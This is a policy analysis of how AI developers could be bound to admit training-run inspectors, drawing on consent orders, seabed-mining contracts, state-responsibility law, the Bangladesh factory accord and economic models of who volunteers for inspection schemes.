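An order usually comes too late to stop the conduct that led to it. Facebook's first order became final more than two and a half years after the 2009 changes. About five years passed between the collection of the data that reached Cambridge Analytica and the $5 billion settlement. A developer can finish a forbidden training run in a month. An order could still help prevent the next run, unless the company has already gained what it wanted from the first.

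An order also binds only the company that signed it. Speaking about the states' suits, OpenAI's spokesman told Levy that the company wants policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". Levy notes that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt the safety measures it had just accepted. If eight developers signed an agreement and one of them broke it, a consent order could put a monitor in that company but would not bind the other seven.

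The federal government can also drop an order. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of FTC orders that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service that it had accused of helping customers produce fake reviews. The order had become final about a year earlier, under the previous president.

State orders offer some protection against this. *Meta settlement marks latest state success, independent of US government* (Wilts, Vasant and colleagues, 2026) describes states acting against companies without federal help. A president cannot cancel a judgment obtained by 51 attorneys general from both parties, although Congress could pass a law overriding state AI rules.

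Other countries would have no such protection. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores*, the US Supreme Court said in 1975 that only the parties to a consent decree can enforce it, even if it was intended to benefit others. An international inspectorate that was not a party would be better off with a well-drafted sale contract, which can give it the right to sue.

Deception law might be more useful before anyone has broken a promise. An agreement could require each developer's chief executive to sign a precise public statement every quarter, for example that the company has declared every training run above 10²⁵ operations. If the statement was false and customers relied on it, the FTC and the states could sue, and investors might be able to sue a listed company. This would make lying riskier, but it wouldn't give any inspector a right of entry, so someone would still have to discover the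 lie, as journalists did in Facebook's case.

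## Companies under contract to an international body, and what their states owe

A consent order gives foreign governments no rights. A company could instead sign a contract with an international body that acts for many governments. Deep-sea mining already works this way. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority controls minerals on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. A company that wants to explore there must sign a contract with the Authority and agree to admit its inspectors. By July 2026 the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

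### What a seabed miner agrees to

Most companies are looking for polymetallic nodules, lumps on the seabed that contain manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper. The 2013 version of the International Seabed Authority's standard contract gives a company the exclusive right to look for nodules in a defined area for 15 years. In exchange, the company accepts the Authority's control over its activities there.

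Inspectors may board any vessel or installation the company uses in its area. The Authority must give reasonable notice of when they will come, how long they will stay and who they are. They can examine the ship's log, its equipment and any records they need to check compliance, and the crew must help them. The Authority can also audit the accounts behind the company's claimed spending on exploration. A company that gives up exploring must notify the Authority before it leaves, so that inspectors can make a last visit.

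Every year the company reports on its work, its environmental monitoring, the quantity of nodules it has collected and its spending, which outside accountants must certify. The Authority can ask for more information and for samples, but the company can keep the design of its equipment secret. An AI contract could similarly require a company to report how much computation a training run used while letting it keep its training methods secret.

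The Authority can inspect a company faster than it can sanction one. Its Council, a group of member states, can suspend or end a contract for "serious persistent and wilful violations" that continue despite written warnings, but it must give 60 days' notice. If the company disputes the decision in that time, the contract continues until a court or tribunal has ruled. For lesser violations the Council can impose fines in proportion to the offence, but it can't collect them until the company has had a reasonable chance to exhaust its appeals.

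The Authority can act much faster against pollution. It can order a company to suspend work immediately if there is a threat of serious harm to the sea, and if the company doesn't comply promptly, the Council can take measures itself and charge the company for them. The contract gives the Authority no similar power over a company that refuses to let inspectors aboard. Sixty days' notice may be quick enough for a 15-year exploration programme, but a month-long training run already under way would finish before the notice expired.

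A company can also leave its contract at any time without penalty, though it remains liable for obligations it already had and must hand over its data on the area it gives up. The Authority cannot leave at will, and neither side can change the terms alone.

### A state behind every company

Because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea binds only the states that have joined it, the International Seabed Authority's *Consolidated Regulations and Recommendations on Prospecting and Exploration* (2015) allows a company to apply for a contract only if its country sponsors it. If the sponsor withdraws and the company can't find another in time, the contract ends.

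Disputes go to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg. The Chamber's final decisions are enforceable in the territory of every state that has joined the Convention, which the United States has never done. The Authority is in a much stronger position than an outside inspectorate would be under somebody else's sale contract, because it is a party to the contract and can take disputes to a specialised court.

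### The Metals Company and its American application

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, explores the Pacific seabed through two subsidiaries. Nauru, a Pacific island state now officially called Naoero, sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining. The firm wanted to start commercial mining, but the Authority had not finished writing the rules for it.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make seabed mining easier under American law, including in international waters. Shortly afterwards, The Metals Company announced that it would pursue commercial mining through an American subsidiary, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) recounts. That mining would fall under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which allows the US government to put observers on a licensee's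 ships. So the company would still face inspection, but by a government that wanted the mining to succeed.

The Metals Company did not give up its contracts with the Authority. Its American subsidiary is a separate company that has signed nothing with the Authority, so the Authority's contract with NORI does not oblige the subsidiary to admit inspectors. The Authority could argue that NORI was breaking its own promises by helping a sister company mine outside the system, but it would have to prove this.

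On 21 July 2025 the Council asked for more information from contractors that might be breaking their obligations. NORI replied that the Council's decision was unlawful. In March 2026 the Authority told NORI that it was one of two contractors needing specific attention and gave it until 31 May to answer questions. NORI asked for the legal basis of the questions, and the chair of the commission in charge replied that the commission was not in session. On 5 June NORI sued, and Tonga Offshore Mining brought a parallel case. These were the first contentious cases the Chamber had received.

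ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) summarises the interim ruling of 18 July. NORI had asked the Chamber to halt the inquiry. The judges unanimously let it continue, but ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain its questions clearly enough for NORI to answer meaningfully. They said they would review whether the Authority treated the company fairly, but not how it used its discretion. Hong concludes in *Before Exploitation Begins* (2026) that the orders preserved the Authority's supervisory role.

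The lawsuit still slowed the Authority down. On 29 June the Chamber's president asked both sides not to do anything that might undercut a later order. According to ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the Authority's commission then received advice to stop considering both NORI's letter about the inquiry and its application for a longer contract. The Authority also tried to keep Nauru out of the interim proceedings, but the Chamber let Nauru speak. The attempt suggests that the Authority did not expect much help from the sponsor.

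NORI's 15-year contract was due to expire on 22 July 2026, which might have given the Authority some leverage. But the Authority had assured the Chamber that it would treat the extension and the inquiry as separate matters, and PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reports that it extended the contract that month. It may have had little choice, because the standard clauses require it to grant an extension to a company that has tried in good faith to comply but could not finish its preparations for reasons beyond its control.

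The Authority's annual session then ended without agreed mining rules (dpa-AFX, *Tiefseebergbau*, 2026). Meanwhile the American route advanced when the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency in charge, certified an exploration application from the American subsidiary. On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA, alleging that it had withheld documents the public had a right to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Another firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., had cleared an early stage of the same process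 by June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

A company can keep its contract with an international body while a sister company prepares to do the same work under a friendlier government. More than a year after the Council first asked for information, NORI had faced no known penalty. An AI developer could similarly let inspectors into the subsidiary under contract and train its largest model in another.

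### What the 2011 opinion requires of sponsors

In 2010 Nauru feared that it could not afford to pay for damage that NORI might cause, so it proposed asking the Chamber what a sponsor would owe. The Chamber replied in February 2011 with a unanimous advisory opinion, its first decision, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011). The opinion is not binding, but lawyers treat it as the main authority on sponsorship.

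Under the Convention, a sponsoring state has the "responsibility to ensure" that its company complies. In ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Chamber interpreted this as a duty of due diligence. The state must "deploy adequate means" and "do the utmost" to make the company comply, but it does not guarantee compliance. What this duty requires can change with scientific knowledge, and riskier activities call for greater care.

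The sponsor must also pass laws and take administrative measures that are reasonably appropriate for securing compliance. These must stay in force as long as the contract does, and the sponsor should keep them up to date. The Chamber left the details to each state but suggested that the measures might include active supervision of the company.

The Chamber held that a state cannot meet its obligations just by signing a sponsorship agreement with the company, mainly because the Convention expressly calls for laws and administrative measures. It added that only the company could invoke such an agreement against the state, and that other countries might never see it and so could not check whether the sponsoring state had met its obligations. The same objections would apply to an AI treaty that let a government comply by signing a confidential access agreement with each developer. CAISI's unpublished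 agreements would be a poor substitute for a law for the same reason.

A sponsor that has taken the necessary measures owes nothing for damage its company causes. If the company can't pay, the victims may get no compensation, so the Chamber suggested that the Authority could set up a trust fund. A sponsor that fails to take those measures is liable under the Convention only if its failure contributed to damage. But the Chamber noted that under general international law, a state can be responsible for breaking an obligation even if no material damage follows. An AI treaty should follow that general rule, because a missed inspection rarely causes a measurable loss.

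The Chamber also warned against sponsors "of convenience". If poorer countries had lighter duties, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries there to escape stricter controls. The Chamber therefore held sponsors to the same general duties whatever their wealth. But small states have less capacity to carry out those duties. Nauru, with about 12,000 people, would struggle to supervise a mining ship thousands of kilometres away. An AI treaty would do better to put duties on both the country where the developer is headquartered and the country where its chips are.

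### When a private company turns away treaty inspectors

Suppose several governments sign a treaty that limits training runs, and a private developer refuses to let the treaty's inspectors into its data centre. Whether the developer's government has broken international law depends on general rules that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts regard several of the Commission's articles as customary law, which binds states even though the articles are not a treaty.

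Under Article 2, in the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. A private company's conduct is not normally attributable to its state. Articles 4 to 11, in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), set out when conduct does count as the state's own. The most relevant to an AI company are these:

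- Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, courts and police. If police officers block the inspectors, the state has blocked them.
- Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, while they are exercising it. A developer that merely sells software to the government would not qualify.
- Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. A minister's telephone call telling the company to refuse would be enough, if anyone could prove it.
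- Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

Owning shares in a company does not by itself make a state responsible for what the company does. The American government's stake of about 10% in Intel, for example, does not make Intel's decisions acts of the United States. The International Court of Justice also set a high standard for control in 1986, when it held that American money, weapons and training for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not make the United States responsible for all the rebels' conduct.

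A state can still be responsible for its own failure to act. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice found that the seizure was not at first attributable to Iran, but that Iran had breached its duty to protect the embassy by doing nothing to stop the attack. Once Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, the militants' conduct became Iran's own. A government that stood by while a developer kept inspectors out could likewise be responsible for its own inaction and, if it endorsed and prolonged the refusal, for the developer's conduct.

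### How the treaty's wording changes the answer

If the treaty requires the state to give inspectors access, the state breaks the treaty when they fail to get in, even if the company acted on its own and the government tried hard to persuade it. Force majeure, which excuses a state when events make performance materially impossible, would rarely apply, since a government has courts and police to enforce access.

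Domestic law would not excuse the state either. Under Article 3 of the Commission's articles, an act can be wrongful under international law even if it is lawful at home. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties likewise bars a state from using its own law to justify breaking a treaty. The United States would therefore be in breach even if an American court held that inspectors needed a warrant and Congress had passed no law that allowed one.

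However, a state's breach of international law does not by itself get inspectors into a company. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the cases of 51 Mexicans because police had not properly told them of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that American courts could not enforce the ruling without legislation, and that the president could not change this alone. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August. The international court later found that the United States had breached its obligations by allowing the execution. A treaty on AI inspections should therefore require each government to pass an access law before the treaty takes effect for it.

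A treaty might instead require only best efforts. The company's refusal would then put the state in breach only if the state had not done enough to overcome it. A government that had no law on access, or never used the one it had, would probably fail that test. A government that went to court promptly and lost might pass it, even though the inspectors would still have no access. A best-efforts standard also suits a government that secretly wants the company to refuse, because it can file a weak lawsuit and point to it as evidence of good faith.

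The Seabed Disputes Chamber interpreted the "responsibility to ensure" as a duty to try rather than a guarantee. A tribunal might read a treaty that requires states to "ensure that developers admit inspectors" the same way. Wording such as "the state shall provide access within 48 hours" would leave less room for argument.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol requires a state to provide access to any place on a nuclear site. For some other locations, a state that cannot provide access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency by other means. An AI treaty could copy this distinction by guaranteeing access to declared data centres and accepting best efforts for places such as an employee's home.

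If the company has signed a contract with the verification body but its state has not, the state owes the body no access. If the company refused access, it would break the contract, and the body could bring a claim against it. The government could order the company to refuse without breaching any duty to the body, unless another treaty applied. For example, the New York Convention might oblige the state's courts to enforce an arbitration award against the company, but only after the body had won its case.

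| | Treaty promises access | Treaty promises best efforts | Only the company signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company refuses on its own | State is in breach | State is in breach if it did too little | Company breaks its contract |
| Government orders the refusal | State is in breach | State is in breach | State usually breaks no duty |
| No domestic law allows entry | No excuse | Probably a breach in itself | State had no duty to pass one |
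| Who can complain | Other treaty parties | Other treaty parties, who must show a lack of effort | The verification body, against the company |

A state in breach must stop the violation and make full reparation. If it doesn't, an injured state may take proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending some of its own obligations to that state. Countermeasures are risky in an inspection treaty. If one country were refused access to a data centre and responded by closing its own to inspectors, both would lose the information they had signed the treaty to get.

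### The Bangladesh factory accord

Companies have accepted strict inspections by contract, without a treaty. On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that contained several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the five-year Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers.

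A safety inspector independent of both brands and factories ran the inspections. The programme published the results and repair plans. Each brand paid towards the cost according to how much clothing it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. The brands promised to require their suppliers to accept inspections and repairs, to negotiate prices that let suppliers afford the work, and to stop buying from any factory that still refused after warnings.

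Disputes went first to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee had 21 days to decide. Either side could then take the case to binding arbitration, and the award was enforceable under the New York Convention. The unions had signed the agreement themselves, so they could bring claims directly.

The unions used this right twice. In 2016 they brought arbitrations against two brands, accusing them of failing to make suppliers complete repairs on time and failing to help make the repairs affordable. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered the cases. In September 2017 the arbitrators ruled that the claims could proceed and that the brands' names would stay confidential. One brand settled that December on undisclosed terms. The other agreed in January 2018 to pay $2 million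 towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for the unions' work with garment workers.

Those settlements show that an inspection contract between private parties can have real financial consequences, but they took about a year and a half, which would be far too slow for AI. The agreement also allowed a faster commercial sanction. If a factory kept inspectors out, all the signatory brands could stop ordering from it at once, without waiting for an arbitrator.

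That sanction is harder to copy in AI. The brands bought from the factories, whereas a leading AI developer buys from its cloud provider, so the party that needs inspecting often has more bargaining power. The nearest equivalent would be for all the main chipmakers and cloud companies to agree to stop supplying any developer that refused inspectors.

The agreement's weakest point was that the host country, Bangladesh, had not signed it. After a dispute between a factory owner and the inspectors, the High Court ordered the programme to leave. It kept operating under extensions until 1 June 2020, when the RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi organisation, took over the inspections in a negotiated handover. Factory owners, who had no seats on the original committee, received a third of the seats on the new council's board, which gave the industry a say in running the inspections.

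The brands continued their own commitments under a second agreement in 2018. In September 2021, brands and unions signed the International Accord for Health and Safety in the Textile and Garment Industry, which kept binding arbitration and allowed for expansion to other countries. A programme for Pakistan followed in 2023, and the parties renewed the international agreement that November.

### A contract for an AI company

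A verification body could start signing contracts with companies before any treaty exists. The Bangladesh programme operated through a foundation under Dutch law, and AI companies and governments could set up a similar one. The foundation could hire inspectors, hold evidence and take companies to arbitration. Several developers could sign a common agreement, as the brands did, so that rivals would be bound by the same terms.

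Giving the companies a reason to stay would be harder. The Seabed Authority can offer a miner an exclusive right to part of the ocean floor, which the miner loses if it leaves. An AI verification body has nothing comparable to grant. Governments could create an incentive by allowing only companies under contract to sell advanced models in their markets or import the newest chips. Without that, the body could offer little more than a good reputation and the assurance that rivals face the same inspections.

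The inspection and arbitration terms in the stronger clause for a chip sale would also work in a direct contract. The seabed and garment cases suggest several changes and additions:

| Subject | Experience so far | Term for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The Metals Company's American subsidiary is outside NORI's contract | The parent signs for every company under its control |
| Notice of visits | The Seabed Authority must give reasonable notice | Inspectors may arrive unannounced a set number of times a year |
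| Leaving | A miner can leave at any time without penalty | Twelve months' notice and a full count of chips before release |
| Penalties | A miner can delay fines until it has exhausted its appeals | The company pays a deposit in advance, and an emergency arbitrator can release it to the body |
| Urgent action | The Authority can halt work that threatens the sea, but not for a refused inspection | A refusal pauses the largest training runs until inspectors get in |
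| Inquiries | NORI won an order for clearer questions | The contract sets out the procedure and deadlines for both sides in advance |
| The state | Bangladesh had not agreed to the inspections | The home and host governments pass access laws before inspections begin |

Companies might resist the first of these terms most, because large companies use subsidiaries to limit what each contract covers. But a narrower contract would leave some subsidiaries uncovered. The body would also need the company to update its list of subsidiaries and data centres every quarter, with its chief executive signing each update.

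A fair procedure would protect the international body as well as the company. NORI obtained its order partly because the Authority had not answered its questions about the inquiry. A developer with good lawyers could use similar mistakes to delay an inspection for months. If the contract stated the grounds for an inquiry and gave the company five days to answer, the company would have fewer reasonable complaints. The inspection should go ahead while any appeal is heard.

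The last term depends on governments, so a company cannot promise it. The contract could require a certificate from each government, as the Seabed Authority does from sponsors, but with a copy of the access law attached for other countries to read. If a government repealed the law, the company would have to notify the body at once and allow a final inspection.

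## Which companies volunteer and which stay out

A contract with a verification body covers only the companies that sign it, so what inspectors learn depends on who volunteers. Economists have two theories with opposite predictions about this. In disclosure models, almost every company lets outsiders check it, because refusing suggests it has something to hide. Under adverse selection, companies with something to hide stay away or join a lax scheme to look respectable.

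### When silence gives a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published models of a seller that knows how good its product is and can prove it. Suppose buyers assume that any silent seller has goods of average quality. The seller with the best goods loses by staying silent, so it discloses. That lowers the average among the remaining silent sellers, which gives the next best a reason to disclose too. This repeats until only the seller with the worst goods is silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that its goods are the worst.

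If this worked for AI, every company but the worst would admit inspectors without a law requiring it. But the models assume that disclosure is easy for a company and impossible to fake. They also assume that outsiders know the company has something to disclose, treat silence as bad news, and can act on it, for example by buying elsewhere. If some companies stay silent for innocent reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, outsiders cannot tell them from companies hiding bad news, and the process can stop early.

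In George Akerlof's 1970 account of adverse selection, used-car buyers cannot check quality, so they offer an average price and owners of good cars stop selling. With voluntary inspections, which companies join depends on how likely inspectors are to find violations. Guilty companies stay out if inspectors would catch them and nobody punishes absence. If inspectors would probably miss the violations but membership reassures the public, guilty companies have the most to gain by joining.

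### Five companies and an inspector

Suppose an agreement caps the size of training runs. Of five companies, A has hidden no violations, B one, C two, D four and E eight, for a total of 15. Admitting inspectors costs each company $5 million in staff time and disruption. The inspectors find every violation, and each one costs the company $10 million.

A company joins if the reward for joining plus the penalty for staying out exceeds these costs, which are $5 million for A, $15 million for B, $25 million for C, $45 million for D and $85 million for E.

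| Reward for joining | Penalty for staying out | Who joins | Violations found | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Nobody | 0 | 15 |
| $10 million | None | A | 0 | 15 |
| $10 million | $10 million | A and B | 1 | 14 |
| $30 million | None | A, B and C | 3 | 12 |
| $10 million | $40 million | A, B, C and D | 7 | 8 |
| $10 million | $80 million | All five | 15 | 0 |

With a $10 million reward and no penalty, the inspectors can truthfully report that every company they visited kept the agreement, even though all 15 violations remain at companies they didn't visit. A clean record is evidence about the whole industry only if the companies that stay out resemble those that join, and here they stay out because they differ. Inspectors find more violations as participation improves, so a rising count can be a sign of progress.

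A reward and a penalty of the same size have the same effect on a company's choice, but they don't cost the same. Offering each company a $90 million reward brings in all five and costs whoever pays it $450 million. A penalty of the same size also brings in all five, so no company has to pay it.

In the disclosure models, customers' suspicion replaces the official penalty. Suppose customers assume that each company outside the scheme has the average number of violations for outsiders, and each presumed violation costs the company $10 million. At first the average is three, so staying out costs $30 million, and A, B and C join. The average for D and E is six, which raises the cost of staying out to $60 million, so D joins too. E stays out because suspicion costs it $80 million and joining would cost $85 million. The scheme doesn't need a government, but it does need customers to presume the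 right number of violations. If they presumed only one per outsider, only A would join.

Weak inspectors can reverse the order. If they find only one violation in ten, each hidden violation costs a member $1 million on average. If membership also discourages journalists and regulators from looking, and this is worth $2 million per violation, then with a reward of $2 million and no penalty, D and E now join while A, B and C stay out. The inspectors would have more than a one-in-four chance of missing all 12 violations at D and E.

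### Website seals

Something like this happened with the seals that websites display to show they are trustworthy. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman (2009) tested whether they are, using about half a million popular sites, in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*. His data came from SiteAdvisor, where he sat on the advisory board. The company's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware.

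Of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. TRUSTe charged the sites it certified and relied mostly on the sites' assessments of themselves. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed and all the others had to make changes before they passed.

In TRUSTe's defence, its rules were mainly about privacy and did not restrict spyware, so a site could honestly earn the seal and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But a visitor could mistake the seal for a general sign of safety, and the public could misread an AI company's audit in the same way.

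The seal's members became less trustworthy over time. By Edelman's measure, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 were. He had to judge the early members by their later behaviour. The founders were reputable companies that wanted to avoid regulation, and more dubious sites later benefited from the reputation the founders had built. An AI scheme started by leading developers could also attract less trustworthy members as it grew.

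A stricter privacy seal from BBBOnLine did better. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though the numbers are too small to be sure that its sites were more trustworthy than average. But its detailed checks were slow, few sites joined, and it eventually closed to new applicants.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The main American chemical trade association created the Responsible Care program in 1989, after a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members adopted codes containing more than 100 management practices and assessed their own progress. No outsider had to check them, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

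In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox studied membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, using data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared them with those of similarly sized facilities in the same business. Large and well-known firms were more likely to be members, but so were firms that polluted more than their peers. Some members probably joined to protect a good reputation, and others to shield themselves from criticism.

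Members also reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. The evidence that dirtier firms joined is therefore stronger than the evidence that joining slowed their reductions. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

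The researchers could compare members with non-members only because the government required both to report toxic emissions. There is no equivalent public record of AI training runs. If the worst developers stayed out of a voluntary scheme, or joined it to deflect scrutiny, outsiders might never be able to show it.

### Schemes that could punish their members

A comparison of four trade association programmes suggests that expelling rule-breakers helps prevent adverse selection, where dirtier firms are more likely to join. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) describes Lenox's study with Jennifer Nash of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection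 had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Lenox offers expulsion as a conjectured explanation, and four programmes are too few to rule out others.

Outside audits have a mixed record. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* found that, at about 3,700 American facilities, joining ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with outside auditors, improved compliance with the law. Responsible Care made outside certification mandatory from 2005, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants, so an auditor can confirm that a company has a management system without making it pollute less.

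King thinks effective self-regulation programmes have features in common, including impartial checks and someone outside the industry with the power to discipline members, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. American nuclear operators had both. King and Lenox recount that the operators' own safety institute twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

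Self-policing works least well at companies with poor compliance records. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that these companies were significantly less likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short) found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer accidental toxic releases on average, but the evidence for this came only from facilities with clean records. Regulators nevertheless reduced their scrutiny of self-policing facilities. In the five-company example, D and E volunteer to get that kind of relief.

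### Which AI companies have volunteered

Sixteen companies eventually signed the White House's 2023 commitments on AI. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned those commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%.

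This order fits the disclosure models, in which the companies with the most to show disclose first. But the first group also included most of the largest developers, which had more staff to write reports and more AI models to report on. The study measures what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did, and it has no comparison group of companies that never signed.

Other results don't fit the disclosure models well. Eleven of the 16 companies published nothing that earned a point on protecting model weights, and the commitments set no penalty for that. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that publishing too much about security could undermine it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a silent company is careful or negligent, which removes the pressure on both kinds to disclose. Eight of the companies automatically met the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images because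 they made no audio or image models.

The list of companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 is a poor guide to which companies behave well. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly circulated the draft beforehand, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had helped to gather support. Yet Microsoft (73.3%) scored higher on the 2023 commitments than Meta (66.7%) and Nvidia (50.0%), and Amazon tied with Meta. Microsoft and Amazon may have disliked terms that a competitor had drafted, or seen little value in another promise.

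By May 2026, NIST had announced CAISI testing agreements with five developers. Microsoft was one of them, but Meta, Amazon and Nvidia were not, and none of the five was Chinese. A Chinese company with nothing to hide could still stay out, because its government might forbid it to give unreleased models to an American agency.

### Testing a model without consent

Some developers, including many in China, publish their models' weights, so anyone can test those models without an agreement. Testers can measure what a model can do, remove its safeguards and train it further to see how dangerous it could become. CAISI evaluated several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025 and found that agents built on them were much easier to hijack than agents built on leading American models.

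Published weights also allow a partial check on a training ceiling. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) that the model uses on each token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek's V3 model uses 37 billion parameters per token, and the company reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That training run would exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations but not one of 10²⁵. A tester can confirm the number of parameters from the published files but has to trust the developer about the number of tokens. The files also contain no information about models the developer has not released. Testers get the weights no earlier than the public does.

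With a closed model, outsiders can usually test only the version on public sale, with its safeguards in place.

### Volunteering the cleanest site

A company can join a scheme but exclude the parts of its business where violations occur. King and Lenox mention rare cases in which a facility or business unit joined Responsible Care without the rest of its company. An AI developer could similarly offer only one data centre for inspection. It could also let evaluators report on its released models but not its internal ones, as OpenAI has done with Transluce.

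Suppose company D has ten data centres and committed its four violations at four different ones. If D chooses which site to show, the inspectors will find nothing. If they choose one at random, they have a 40% chance of picking a site with a violation. With three random sites the chance rises to 83%. If all four violations were at one site, three random visits would include it only 30% of the time.

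The inspectors need a complete list to choose from. The IAEA lacks one in the nuclear-weapon states because each government draws up its own list. If D has an eleventh data centre that it never declared, inspectors cannot select it. Random selection also works for models and training runs, provided the company has to list the internal ones too. But it does not cover E if E never joins.

### Bringing in the companies that stay out

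A penalty for staying out has to be large enough to make the worst offender join. In the example, a $40 million penalty on top of a $10 million reward brings in four of the five companies, but the fifth, E, has more than half of the violations. The verifier doesn't know how many violations E has, so it can't know how large the penalty needs to be. Penalties also hurt some innocent companies. A start-up with nothing to hide might stay out and pay the penalty because it would find inspection very expensive.

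Someone must also have the power to penalize companies that stay out. Lenox points out that antitrust law prevents companies from retaliating against rivals that refuse to join a scheme, so governments usually have to impose the penalty. The United States already imposes similar penalties on foreign companies that miss export checks. The threat would have little effect on a developer that neither sells in the country nor buys its chips.

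Governments could instead reserve benefits for members. Lenox suggests lower fines, preference in public contracts and favourable treatment for permits. These require no power over outsiders, but they also go to honest companies that would have joined anyway. If inspections are weak, the benefits also attract companies that want to hide bad practices, so a scheme with generous benefits needs strict inspections and a willingness to expel members. Lighter inspection is the worst benefit to offer. If a government offers it at all, the pollution studies suggest limiting it to companies with clean records.

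A scheme could also make joining cheaper for guilty companies. If each violation declared on joining cost $2 million instead of $10 million, E would join for anything above $21 million instead of $85 million. Some companies might deliberately break the ceiling just before joining, so the discount should cover only violations from before the scheme was announced.

A verifier that cannot reward or penalise companies could still make refusals more informative by sending every developer the same request on the same day, with the same protection for trade secrets, and publishing each answer. A company that refused could no longer claim that nobody had asked, or that the terms favoured a rival. This would put more pressure on a company that depends on public trust than on one whose government had told it to refuse.
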